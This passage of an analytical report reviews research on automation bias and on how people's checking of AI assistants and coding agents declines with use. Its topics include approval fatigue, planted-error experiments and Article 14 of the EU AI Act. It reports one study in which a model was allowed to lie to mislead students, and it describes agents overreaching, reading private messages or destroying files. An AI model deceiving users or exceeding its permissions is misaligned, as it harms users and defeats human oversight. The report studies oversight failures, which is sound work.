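Errors can be harder to notice in an AI's answer than in a car's steering, because a wrong answer may be as fluent as a correct one. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) varied how visible the errors were. They had 36 people use a coding agent on six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks because of an error in two, and passed them despite an error in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, but they still missed 43 of the 71 errors that the checks did not catch. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

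Hidden errors also delay or prevent feedback. In a running tally like Guo and Yang's, an undiscovered error would probably count as another success. Halfway through the coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three programs had performed. The share of hidden errors they caught then rose from 28% to 51%, although their confidence barely changed. Everyone received this feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

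Over-trust should be less dangerous when people have more time to respond. According to *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, a driver can take tens of seconds to respond to a complex situation, which may be longer than they have. Someone reading an AI's answer can check a claim the next morning. But people don't necessarily use the extra time. Participants in the coding experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of that difference is probably time spent fixing the errors they found.

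Checking one AI answer can take far more effort than glancing at the road. If people should check less often when each check takes more effort, that justifies fewer checks. In interviews with 12 regular users, Dissanayake and colleagues found that people checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time. But people who skip checks also miss the evidence that would have lowered their trust.

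AI users have an advantage over drivers because they can undo some mistakes. A writer can correct a draft before sending it, and a programmer can restore an earlier version of a file, but only if they notice the mistake. Agents can also do things that nobody can reverse, such as making private data public, which removes much of this advantage.

Frequent changes to an AI system could lead users to trust it too much or too little. As with a car's software updates, good experience with an old version can mislead users about a new one, but users who remember the old version's mistakes may also trust a better one too little. An update that improves a system overall can still bring new failures. Mitchell and colleagues cite work by Yin and colleagues in which efforts to improve models' reasoning made them more likely to invent tools or misuse real ones.

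Over-trust in an AI assistant should be harder to correct than over-trust in a car, but less often disastrous. AI agents are more worrying because their errors can be hidden and cause permanent harm.

### Five predictions that could fail

1. Trust in an AI system rises within a few sessions of good results and then levels off, as it did after about five drives with adaptive cruise control. The prediction fails if trust stays flat despite good results, or keeps climbing steadily for months.

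2. People check less as they gain experience, and their checking falls further when errors are hidden than when equally frequent errors are visible. The driving trials disagree about whether monitoring declines at all, so this is less secure. It fails if checking holds steady, or falls just as much when errors are visible.

3. Reminders and approval requests come to produce token responses, like the Tesla drivers' nudges. An approval request may wear out faster than a takeover request, because many agents ask before certain kinds of action whether or not anything is wrong. Quicker approvals would not be enough to confirm this, since users may simply have learned to read the requests faster. They would also have to catch fewer harmful ones.

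4. A visible error makes people check more, but only for a time. Drivers regained their trust after a mild malfunction within a single overtaking manoeuvre. The prediction fails if an error has no effect on checking, or if people remain more careful for months.

5. A general warning that AI makes mistakes does little to help people catch hidden errors. A class on the car's limits did not prevent the test-track crashes. A warning that substantially improved detection would refute this.

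The coding experiment offers some early support for the prediction about visible errors. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors that came in the task straight after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. However, those 11 tasks came from only six people, and overall, participants caught about as many hidden errors after a visible one as before it.

Planting known errors tests over-trust better than asking for trust ratings, because researchers can count how many errors people miss.

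### What happens when people look less often

To stop a harmful action, a person has to look at it, notice that it is harmful and act before the damage is done. The share of harmful actions caught is therefore

chance of looking × chance of noticing × chance of acting in time

The chance of noticing applies only to harmful actions the person has looked at, and the chance of acting in time applies only to those they have noticed.

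Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. Its user looks at 60% of the actions, notices half of the harmful ones among them, and stops 90% of those in time. On average, the user stops 10 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 2.7 harmful actions. If the user looks at half as many actions, the average falls to 1.35. The table compares this user with a much better supervisor.

| Hypothetical user | Looking | Noticing | Acting in time | Caught | Missed |
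|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 60% | 50% | 90% | 2.7 | 7.3 |
| Ordinary user, looking half as often | 30% | 50% | 90% | 1.35 | 8.65 |
| Excellent supervisor | 95% | 95% | 99% | 8.93 | 1.07 |
| Excellent supervisor, looking half as often | 47.5% | 95% | 99% | 4.47 | 5.53 |

Complacency does the most damage where supervision used to work well. When the excellent supervisor looks half as often, the number of harmful actions that get through rises about fivefold. For the ordinary user it rises by only 18%, because most were already getting through.

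A reminder may make people check more often, but it won't necessarily help them notice errors. Some participants in the coding experiment ran tests that could not have revealed the hidden error, and others misread evidence of it.

At ten seconds per action, the ordinary user spends nearly 17 hours looking at 6,000 actions, or about six hours for each harmful action stopped. A user who concentrates on deletions and payments might see just as many harmful actions in far less time. The number of actions someone looks at is therefore a poor measure of how well they supervise.

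The same arithmetic complicates Krikorian's argument that almost perfect systems are the dangerous ones, because an improvement makes users less safe only if reduced supervision lets through more harm than the added reliability prevents. Suppose a new version of the agent takes one harmful action instead of 10, and the ordinary user stops checking altogether. One harmful action gets through, compared with 7.3 before. If all the harms are equally serious, the user is safer with the new version unsupervised than with the old one supervised. But if the new version took two harmful actions, the excellent supervisor, who used to miss only 1.07, would be worse off after ceasing to check.

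*The Handoff Problem (Updated)* recounts that cameras in Google's early self-driving cars recorded employees climbing into the back seat on their commutes. Google then chose to stop depending on supervision and turned to cars that do not need a driver to take over. Its Waymo robotaxis can stop somewhere safe and ask remote staff for advice. An AI agent could similarly halt before an irreversible step, provided it recognised that it needed help.

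### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems and will require their makers to address automation bias, which it mentions by name. High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products (listed in Annex I) and systems for sensitive uses such as education and asylum decisions (Annex III). An ordinary chatbot or coding agent is not high-risk merely because people tend to over-rely on it.

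The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to enable the people who oversee a system, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. Providers must likewise enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

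Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed it. Legislators fast-tracked the amendment to beat that deadline (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), and it entered into force on 27 July. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those covered by Annex I.

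Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, fear that providers will simply tell overseers that automation bias exists. They doubt that this awareness is enough, and argue that the law should be read as requiring measures that reduce the bias. The driving evidence supports their doubt, since drivers who knew they had to intervene still hit obstacles they were looking at.

Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls on providers, although the organisation using the system largely controls workload, training and accountability. That organisation must assign competent people to oversight, but Article 14 does not make it responsible for their awareness of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that overseers may overcorrect and reject sound output because they have learned to distrust the system.

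Article 14 has a stronger rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. If each checker independently caught 27% of errors, like the ordinary user above, the two together would catch 1 − 0.73², or about 47%. In practice they would probably catch fewer, because if one person misses a false match, the other is likely to miss it too.

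Human oversight rules will be hard to enforce because regulators often can't establish what an unbiased overseer would have decided. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A regulator can use a checklist to confirm that a system has a stop button and a warning about automation bias. To find out whether overseers would press the button when they should, the regulator would have to give them cases with known errors and count how many they catch.

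## How people's checking of AI assistants changes with use

Drivers usually had moderate trust in an unfamiliar car at first and trusted it more over their first few drives, but people tend to rely heavily on an AI assistant from the first question. Many have used one before, so experimenters rarely see that trust form. They can still control whether the assistant's answers are right and whether people find out.

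### Five conversations with an assistant

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) varied both. Students answered 30 two-choice questions, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. They got about half right, as they would have by guessing. Each student then discussed five of the questions with a language model and could change their answer after each conversation. The model argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned it and was allowed to lie.

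In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others never did. The table shows how many students ended up agreeing with the model in the fifth conversation.

| Model's first four answers | Student unsure, with feedback | Student unsure, no feedback | Student sure and right, with feedback | Student sure and right, no feedback |
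|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% | Not tested | Not tested |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

The figures for unsure students come from two separate experiments with about 125 people each. The figures for students who were sure come from one experiment with randomly assigned feedback, and each is based on roughly 50 people.

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce students' reliance on the model, though some seem to have vaguely sensed that something was wrong. In the experiment with unsure students, those who had talked to the always-right model rated it as wrong less often than the others did (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but they were no more likely to follow it.

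Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in an AI assistant starts high and is lost rather than gained, but the results for students who were sure of their answer suggest that it can also be gained. On average, 43% of these students gave up a correct answer when they had no feedback. The figure was 67% among those who had seen the model proved right four times and 21% among those who had seen it proved wrong, so feedback changed reliance by about as much in either direction. Unsure students already agreed with the model about 90% of the time without feedback, which left little room for an increase.

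A further experiment, in which everyone received feedback, gave less clear results. In the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. In the fifth, after four right answers, it persuaded 90%, which was not a significant rise. But GPT-5 had argued for the truth more often in the first conversation than in the fifth. With a fairer baseline, chosen after the fact, the rise was significant, from 74% to 90%. A good record mattered much less for human advisers, who persuaded 51% of people after four right answers and 45% after two right and two wrong, compared with 90% and 55% for GPT-5.

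The driving evidence suggested that trust in AI would rise over a few sessions of good results and then level off. These experiments support the rise only for people who can see that the results are good, and only from a high starting level of trust. They provide little evidence on levelling off because they involved few conversations, which in the first experiment lasted little more than a minute on average.

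The instructions also warned students that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically. Many still followed its advice, so the prediction that general warnings do little to help people catch hidden errors looks plausible. But every student received the warning, so nobody can tell how many more would have followed the adviser without it.

Knowing the subject helped people resist the model, but many could still be persuaded. Combining their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that the model could talk 82% of people out of a correct answer they were 50% confident in, and 60% out of one they were 90% confident in. However, the model was trying to mislead them, which an ordinary assistant does not set out to do.

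### When an opinion of the AI does not move

People don't revise their opinion of an AI after every answer, even when they learn whether the answer was right. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. Each person completed ten trials of each task. After every trial, they learned whether the AI had been right, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future. The rating did not change in 67% of cases.

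This looks like a failure to learn, but much of it may be sensible. The researchers compared the ratings with a running tally similar to Guo and Yang's, except that successes and failures count equally. Suppose someone starts with a belief of 70% that is worth ten earlier observations. After one success, the tally gives

(10 × 0.70 + 1) / 11 = 72.7%

After one failure, the estimate is 7/11, or 63.6%. Few people would raise a rating by less than three points, but more would lower one by six. In the experiment, ratings were more likely to change when the outcome was further from what the person expected.

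When ratings did change, they changed by about as much as expected from the tally (a slope of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). Across all trials, the slope was 0.49. The higher figure overstates how well people learned because it leaves out the trials where they reported no change. Biswas and colleagues note that people may have changed their minds slightly without changing their rating.

### Early and late mistakes

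In Proctor's pod trials, passengers ended with the same trust whether the failure came early or late. Research on AI advice has found more lasting effects of order, at least within a session. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani and colleagues (2020) showed people an image classifier that made its errors either early or late, with the same overall accuracy. Early errors lowered trust throughout the session among people who knew the subject. Novices relied on the classifier too much because they couldn't recognise its errors.

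In a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues, people used a tool that recognised activities in cooking videos. Those who saw its strengths first made more errors by following it than those who saw its weaknesses first, but the second group underestimated what it could do.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists made very poor decisions after a run of correct suggestions. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

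| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

By the exact form of the rule of three, ten correct suggestions rule out only error rates above 26%. The AI then made errors at a rate of 30%, so the good start had given the radiologists almost no information about later errors. Because no group saw errors from the beginning, the experiment can't show how much of the damage the good start caused. Some radiologists may already have deferred to the AI on the first mammogram.

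Drivers in Kraus and colleagues' study regained their trust within one overtaking manoeuvre after a mild malfunction, but errors made with high confidence can damage trust for much longer. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2023), people bet on whether an AI's answers were right, and each answer came with a stated level of confidence. Some people saw between one and nine confidently wrong answers early in the sequence.

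| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Winnings after the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 207 cents |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 188 cents |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 158 cents |
| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 118 cents |

One confident error had no clear effect, but after five, people's bets stayed lower for more than 20 questions. The last column counts only winnings from after the errors stopped, so these people lost money partly because they distrusted an AI that had become reliable again. Confident wrong answers also lowered trust more than unconfident correct ones.

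Based on the driving evidence, a visible error should make people more careful, but only for a time. People did become more careful after several errors, and they stayed careful for the rest of the session. A single session is too short to show whether this caution would have faded by the following week.

### Accepting a wrong answer without scrutiny

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In their first experiment, 359 people solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Two thirds of the participants could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had set up to give either the right answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation.

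People consulted the AI assistant on just over half of the puzzles. When it was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time. They solved 71% of the puzzles when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong, while people without AI solved 46%.

The 80% overstates the AI's influence, because people without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and many presumably fell for the same tempting answers. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is better evidence of harm, but the 32% includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat. If they did as well on those as the group without AI, they solved only about 19% of the puzzles on which they consulted the faulty AI. This estimate is rough because people may have turned to the AI for the puzzles they found hardest.

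Access to the AI raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to receive more wrong answers from it. They received no feedback, so they had little reason to suspect errors.

In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some of the 450 participants for correct answers and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These participants rejected the faulty AI's answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback. The experiment can't separate the effects of payment and feedback. Together with the student experiments, though, it is good evidence that people can become more selective about which AI answers they accept within a few questions.

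### Doctors and planted errors

Doctors should be better than students at noticing bad advice, because they know the subject and have more at stake. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

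Physicians with sound recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The average covers all six patients, but the advice contained errors for only three. If the errors affected only those three diagnoses, the loss on each was about 28 points. Some of that loss may have come from lacking correct advice rather than from being misled. Without a group that worked unaided, the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the loss without preventing all of it.

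An AI's real errors can be as persuasive as planted ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA, with its cited sources, and could revise their own answer. They also had to judge whether each source supported CORA's answer.

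The AI assistant CORA raised physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When CORA was wrong and a physician had been right, the physician kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did.

The experiment required these physicians to look at the sources, and this check sometimes seemed to make things worse, though the sources may not have been the cause. A plausible wrong answer could both persuade a physician and make a vaguely related source look supportive. To test whether the sources themselves had an effect, researchers would have to attach supportive-looking sources to wrong answers at random.

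All of these effects occurred within a single session. They show that doctors follow wrong advice from an AI, but not that using it made them more likely to, since they might have followed the same advice on their first day with the system. To show a change, researchers would have to plant errors that are equally hard to spot early and late in the same person's use of the system.

### Rejecting good advice

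When an AI is usually right, distrusting it can lead to more errors than over-relying on it. CORA was right in 171 cases in which the physician had been wrong, and the physician did not adopt its answer in 61 of them (36%). In the 48 cases in which the physician had been right and CORA wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer in 17 (35%). The rates were similar, but rejecting good advice left more than three times as many wrong answers. Accepting bad advice may still be more dangerous if that advice concerned more serious conditions.

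*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared physicians' trust in different AI systems. With a non-agentic reasoning model, physicians trusted a wrong output 67 times and distrusted a correct one 37 times. Both mistakes were less common with an agentic system.

Some figures for automation bias are low partly because they include cases in which it could not occur. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. But the 560 include every case in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Calculated the same way, the rate for Chanda and colleagues' physicians would be 17 of 736, or 2%, even though they gave way in about a third of the cases in which they were initially right and the AI was wrong.

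The pathology experts did not make this mistake more often under time pressure, but their mistakes seemed to be worse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), how strong automation bias is and how long it lasts appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. So no single percentage from these experiments describes how often professionals follow bad advice.

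Doctors may also behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some specialists had a chatbot's help before seeing patients. A classifier could barely distinguish their clinical notes from those of specialists without the chatbot. The researchers call this compelling evidence that the specialists did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote. The result is reassuring, but the notes can't show whether a specialist accepted an assessment that matched their own, or how specialists would have responded to a serious error by the chatbot.

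### Checking in everyday work

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. The workers reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI, and more when they were more confident in themselves.

This survey can't establish that trust in AI makes workers stop thinking, though people often cite it as evidence of that. Confidence may lead people to check less, but people who check less also find fewer errors, which keeps their confidence high. The task may also explain both the confidence and the reduced checking, since someone who asks an AI to tidy a list has more reason to be confident and less to think about than someone who asks it to draft a contract.

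The workers also reported their own thinking from memory, and nobody compared their accounts with what they had done. Lee and colleagues found that some of the workers' effort had shifted towards verifying information and fitting the AI's responses into their work. Because Lee and colleagues surveyed the workers only once, the results can't show whether any of them had checked more when they first used AI.

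Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify users' replies in about 98,000 real conversations with AI assistants, so their data don't depend on what people remember doing. When an answer contained something to check and the user continued the conversation, the user questioned or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or correcting it.

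The true rate of checking could be higher or lower. Someone who looked the answer up elsewhere and found it correct would appear to have accepted it without checking, and someone who read an answer and left is missing from the data. The assistants also gave users little to check with. Almost a third of the answers (31.9%) invoked research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address.

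Users who questioned one answer were more likely to question the next, but much of this pattern arose because users checked more throughout some conversations than others. The analysis follows conversations rather than people over months, so it can't show whether the same user checks less in the tenth week than in the first.

The prediction that people check less as they gain experience therefore remains largely untested for AI assistants. The other half of the prediction, that people supervise worse when errors are hidden, has better support. In the student experiments, agreement with the always-wrong model fell from 56% to 35% over the first four conversations when students learned the answers, and showed no systematic change when they didn't. An office worker who never learns which summaries were wrong is in much the same position as the students without feedback, but has far more than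 five conversations with the assistant.

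## How people's supervision of AI agents changes with use

A coding agent's software can log each request for permission and the user's decision, so researchers know more about how people supervise agents than about how they check an assistant's answers. The logs show that people give agents more freedom as they gain experience. But the logs don't record which approvals were wrong, so it is harder to tell whether these people also miss more mistakes.

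### Approving, watching and reviewing

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in an online shop. The agent reads files, edits some of them and runs commands to test its changes. The programmer can approve each action in advance, watch the agent and interrupt it when something looks wrong, or review the result at the end.

A programmer who approves each action can stop a harmful one before it happens, but may have to answer dozens of requests, most of them trivial. Interrupting the agent only when something looks wrong takes less effort, but the agent can delete a folder before anyone can react. Reviewing only the result leaves the programmer free while the agent works, but it comes too late to stop a message already sent, and the finished code may not show that the agent opened a file of passwords.

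Many people combine these methods. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 115 software practitioners, of whom 69% said they interrupt or redirect agents while the agents are working and 52% said they check the result afterwards. One developer interviewed for *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) first counts how many tests the agent's code passes, then tries out the new feature by hand. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers' oversight starts earlier, when they configure the agent and plan the task. Someone who stops approving actions may therefore still be supervising the agent in other ways.

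### Claude Code's usage logs

The largest dataset comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic analysed how its customers and staff used its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic counted interruptions per turn. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
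| Sessions on full auto-approve | About 20% (users with under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
| Turns that users interrupted | 5% (users with around 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
| Interventions per session, Anthropic staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

Anthropic concludes that experienced customers have moved from approving actions to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. Users who approve every action can refuse a bad one when the agent asks, so they rarely need to interrupt. With auto-approve on, users can stop the agent midway only by interrupting it.

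But the figures would look the same if users were letting more mistakes through. A user who turns on auto-approve and glances at the screen now and then might interrupt more often than a newcomer who approves every action, yet catch fewer mistakes. Interrupting 9% of turns would be excellent supervision if 9% of turns went wrong and the user caught them all, but poor if 30% went wrong. The logs don't show which is the case, because they record the actions users stopped but not the harmful ones they missed.

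Interruptions are also a weak sign of vigilance. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. A user can notice that an agent is stuck without having read anything it did. Longer turns could also explain why interruptions rise from 5% of turns among newcomers to 9% among experienced users. If experienced users' turns last twice as long, they interrupt slightly less often per minute than newcomers do.

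The users with 750 sessions were probably unusual from the start. The analysis of auto-approve covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so a user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750. People who dislike handing over control may have stopped using the agent long before then. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve, and 50 of the other 80 stop using the agent. The share of auto-approvers then rises from 20% to 40% (20 of the remaining 50), although nobody has changed how they supervise the agent.

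Manual approval was the default, so some users may have wanted auto-approve from the first day and taken a while to turn it on. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility and says that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has a commercial interest in the favourable interpretation. The article argues against rules that would require people to approve every action.

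The staff figures are even harder to interpret. Interventions fell by 39% while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, and equally careful staff would intervene less with a better agent. If the success rate rose from 35% to 70%, for example, failures would fall by more than half. But the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the interventions are averaged over all sessions, so the two can't be compared directly.

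### Why a high approval rate proves little

Salerno and colleagues cite a finding that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests, which they link to "approval fatigue". The figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which does not give the number of requests or the period covered. Anthropic's later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a rate of 97%.

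Neither figure shows over-trust by itself, because most requests are probably harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which five are dangerous. A perfect supervisor would refuse only those five and approve 99.5% of requests. A careless supervisor who refused 30 at random would approve only 97%, but would probably approve all five dangerous ones.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its permission requests, and suspects that many approve requests by reflex. The contrast shows that users are willing to say no, but they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which is a much more common reason to object than danger.

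Users' settings are better evidence that they find permission requests tiresome. Anthropic found that 62% of users have at some point turned off the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests turned off. Turning them off may be reasonable on a disposable test machine, but the figures don't separate such cases from risky ones.

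### Dangerous requests that people approved

Anthropic tested whether people read what they approve, using 1,053 paid testers recruited by a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

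This supports the prediction that people come to answer approval requests without much thought. The evidence for a decline is weaker than it looks, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start. The testers were also working in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. Anthropic used the experiment to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, so a poor human result helped its case. Still, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on, before many requests could have made them less careful.

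People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). One group of 34 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated personal assistant through a day of email and travel, approving or refusing each of its 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and people refused these about 60% of the time. Most (88%) allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only 35% let the assistant read private messages and 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling.

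Several differences could explain the gap between 60% and 13.6%. Yan described each action in plain language, and the session ended after 18 requests. More than a third of those requests overstepped, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one planted command. People tend to miss rare problems, as they did with road hazards. Yan's 40% approval rate also overstates how often people made mistakes, because some users would be glad to have the assistant confirm a flight.

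Even careful reading may not be enough if a request doesn't make clear what the agent will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. The researchers examined 290 reports about agents and people's files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the user had approved an uninformative request (some reports involved both). These reports don't show how often unsupervised agents cause no trouble.

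### What developers say about their own habits

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 34% of developers said they were less attentive to permission requests than they used to be, a figure the researchers think is an underestimate. But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If developers have become less careful only with harmless requests, they may be using their attention more sensibly than before.

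*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, makes that less likely. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Yet 61% of this group often approved at least one type of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files, without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and there was no sign that they made up for it with other safeguards.

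Knowing about the risks was not associated with greater care. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. Awareness probably doesn't make people careless; those who approve freely may, for example, run into more problems. But the result gives little reason to expect awareness alone to make people careful.

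Wu and colleagues surveyed developers only once, so they couldn't observe change over time. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice and found change in both directions. One participant recalled using the tools "a lot more cautiously" six months earlier, while others described a growing burden of checking. Among participants who answered both surveys, work shifted significantly towards verification, which could reflect more careful checking or just more code to check.

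### Reviewing finished work

People who review an agent's finished work also miss errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company supervised a web-browsing agent. They ran three tasks at once, and the agent listed its steps as it went. Of the 31 attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical trouble, 16 ended with a wrong result. The hardest task, working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, went wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. The researchers had chosen tasks that sometimes caused errors, so these failure rates are not typical.

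In a later experiment, 12 people used a redesigned display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate overall, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. Similarly, drivers trusted a car more when they could see its planned path.

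Experience with agents may not help people find errors. In the coding experiment with hidden errors, Dissanayake and colleagues found that advanced programmers caught 57% of the errors and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This is evidence against Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users may have better instincts about when to step in. But the experiment had only 36 participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

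In real software projects, programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a pull request, which others can discuss before someone merges it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that 50% of AI agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 38% of people's. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than people's.

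Both findings can be true, since a few heavily discussed pull requests raise the average. Comments are also a poor measure of human attention, because agents now write many of them. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 58% of the agents' pull requests that received a review were reviewed only by other agents. A person helped review the other 42%, compared with 47% for pull requests written by people.

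*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that, in one curated set, 58% of agents' merged pull requests were merged within six minutes of being created. Six minutes is too short to study a large change, but the programmer may have watched the agent write it, and software sometimes does the merging. Review also doesn't simply decline as agents become familiar. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that a growing share of agents' pull requests received some review, although review by anyone other than the author grew only modestly.

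Supervision is also becoming harder as agents run for longer and work in teams. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce, and 58% found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents. A developer told Salerno and colleagues that it was impossible to see what an agent's sub-agents were doing. Better records of agents' work help only if people read them. Participants in *From Watching to Steering* (2026) could see each step an agent had taken, but they looked up particular steps instead of following the whole run, and some cared only about the outcome.

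### The pace compared with driving

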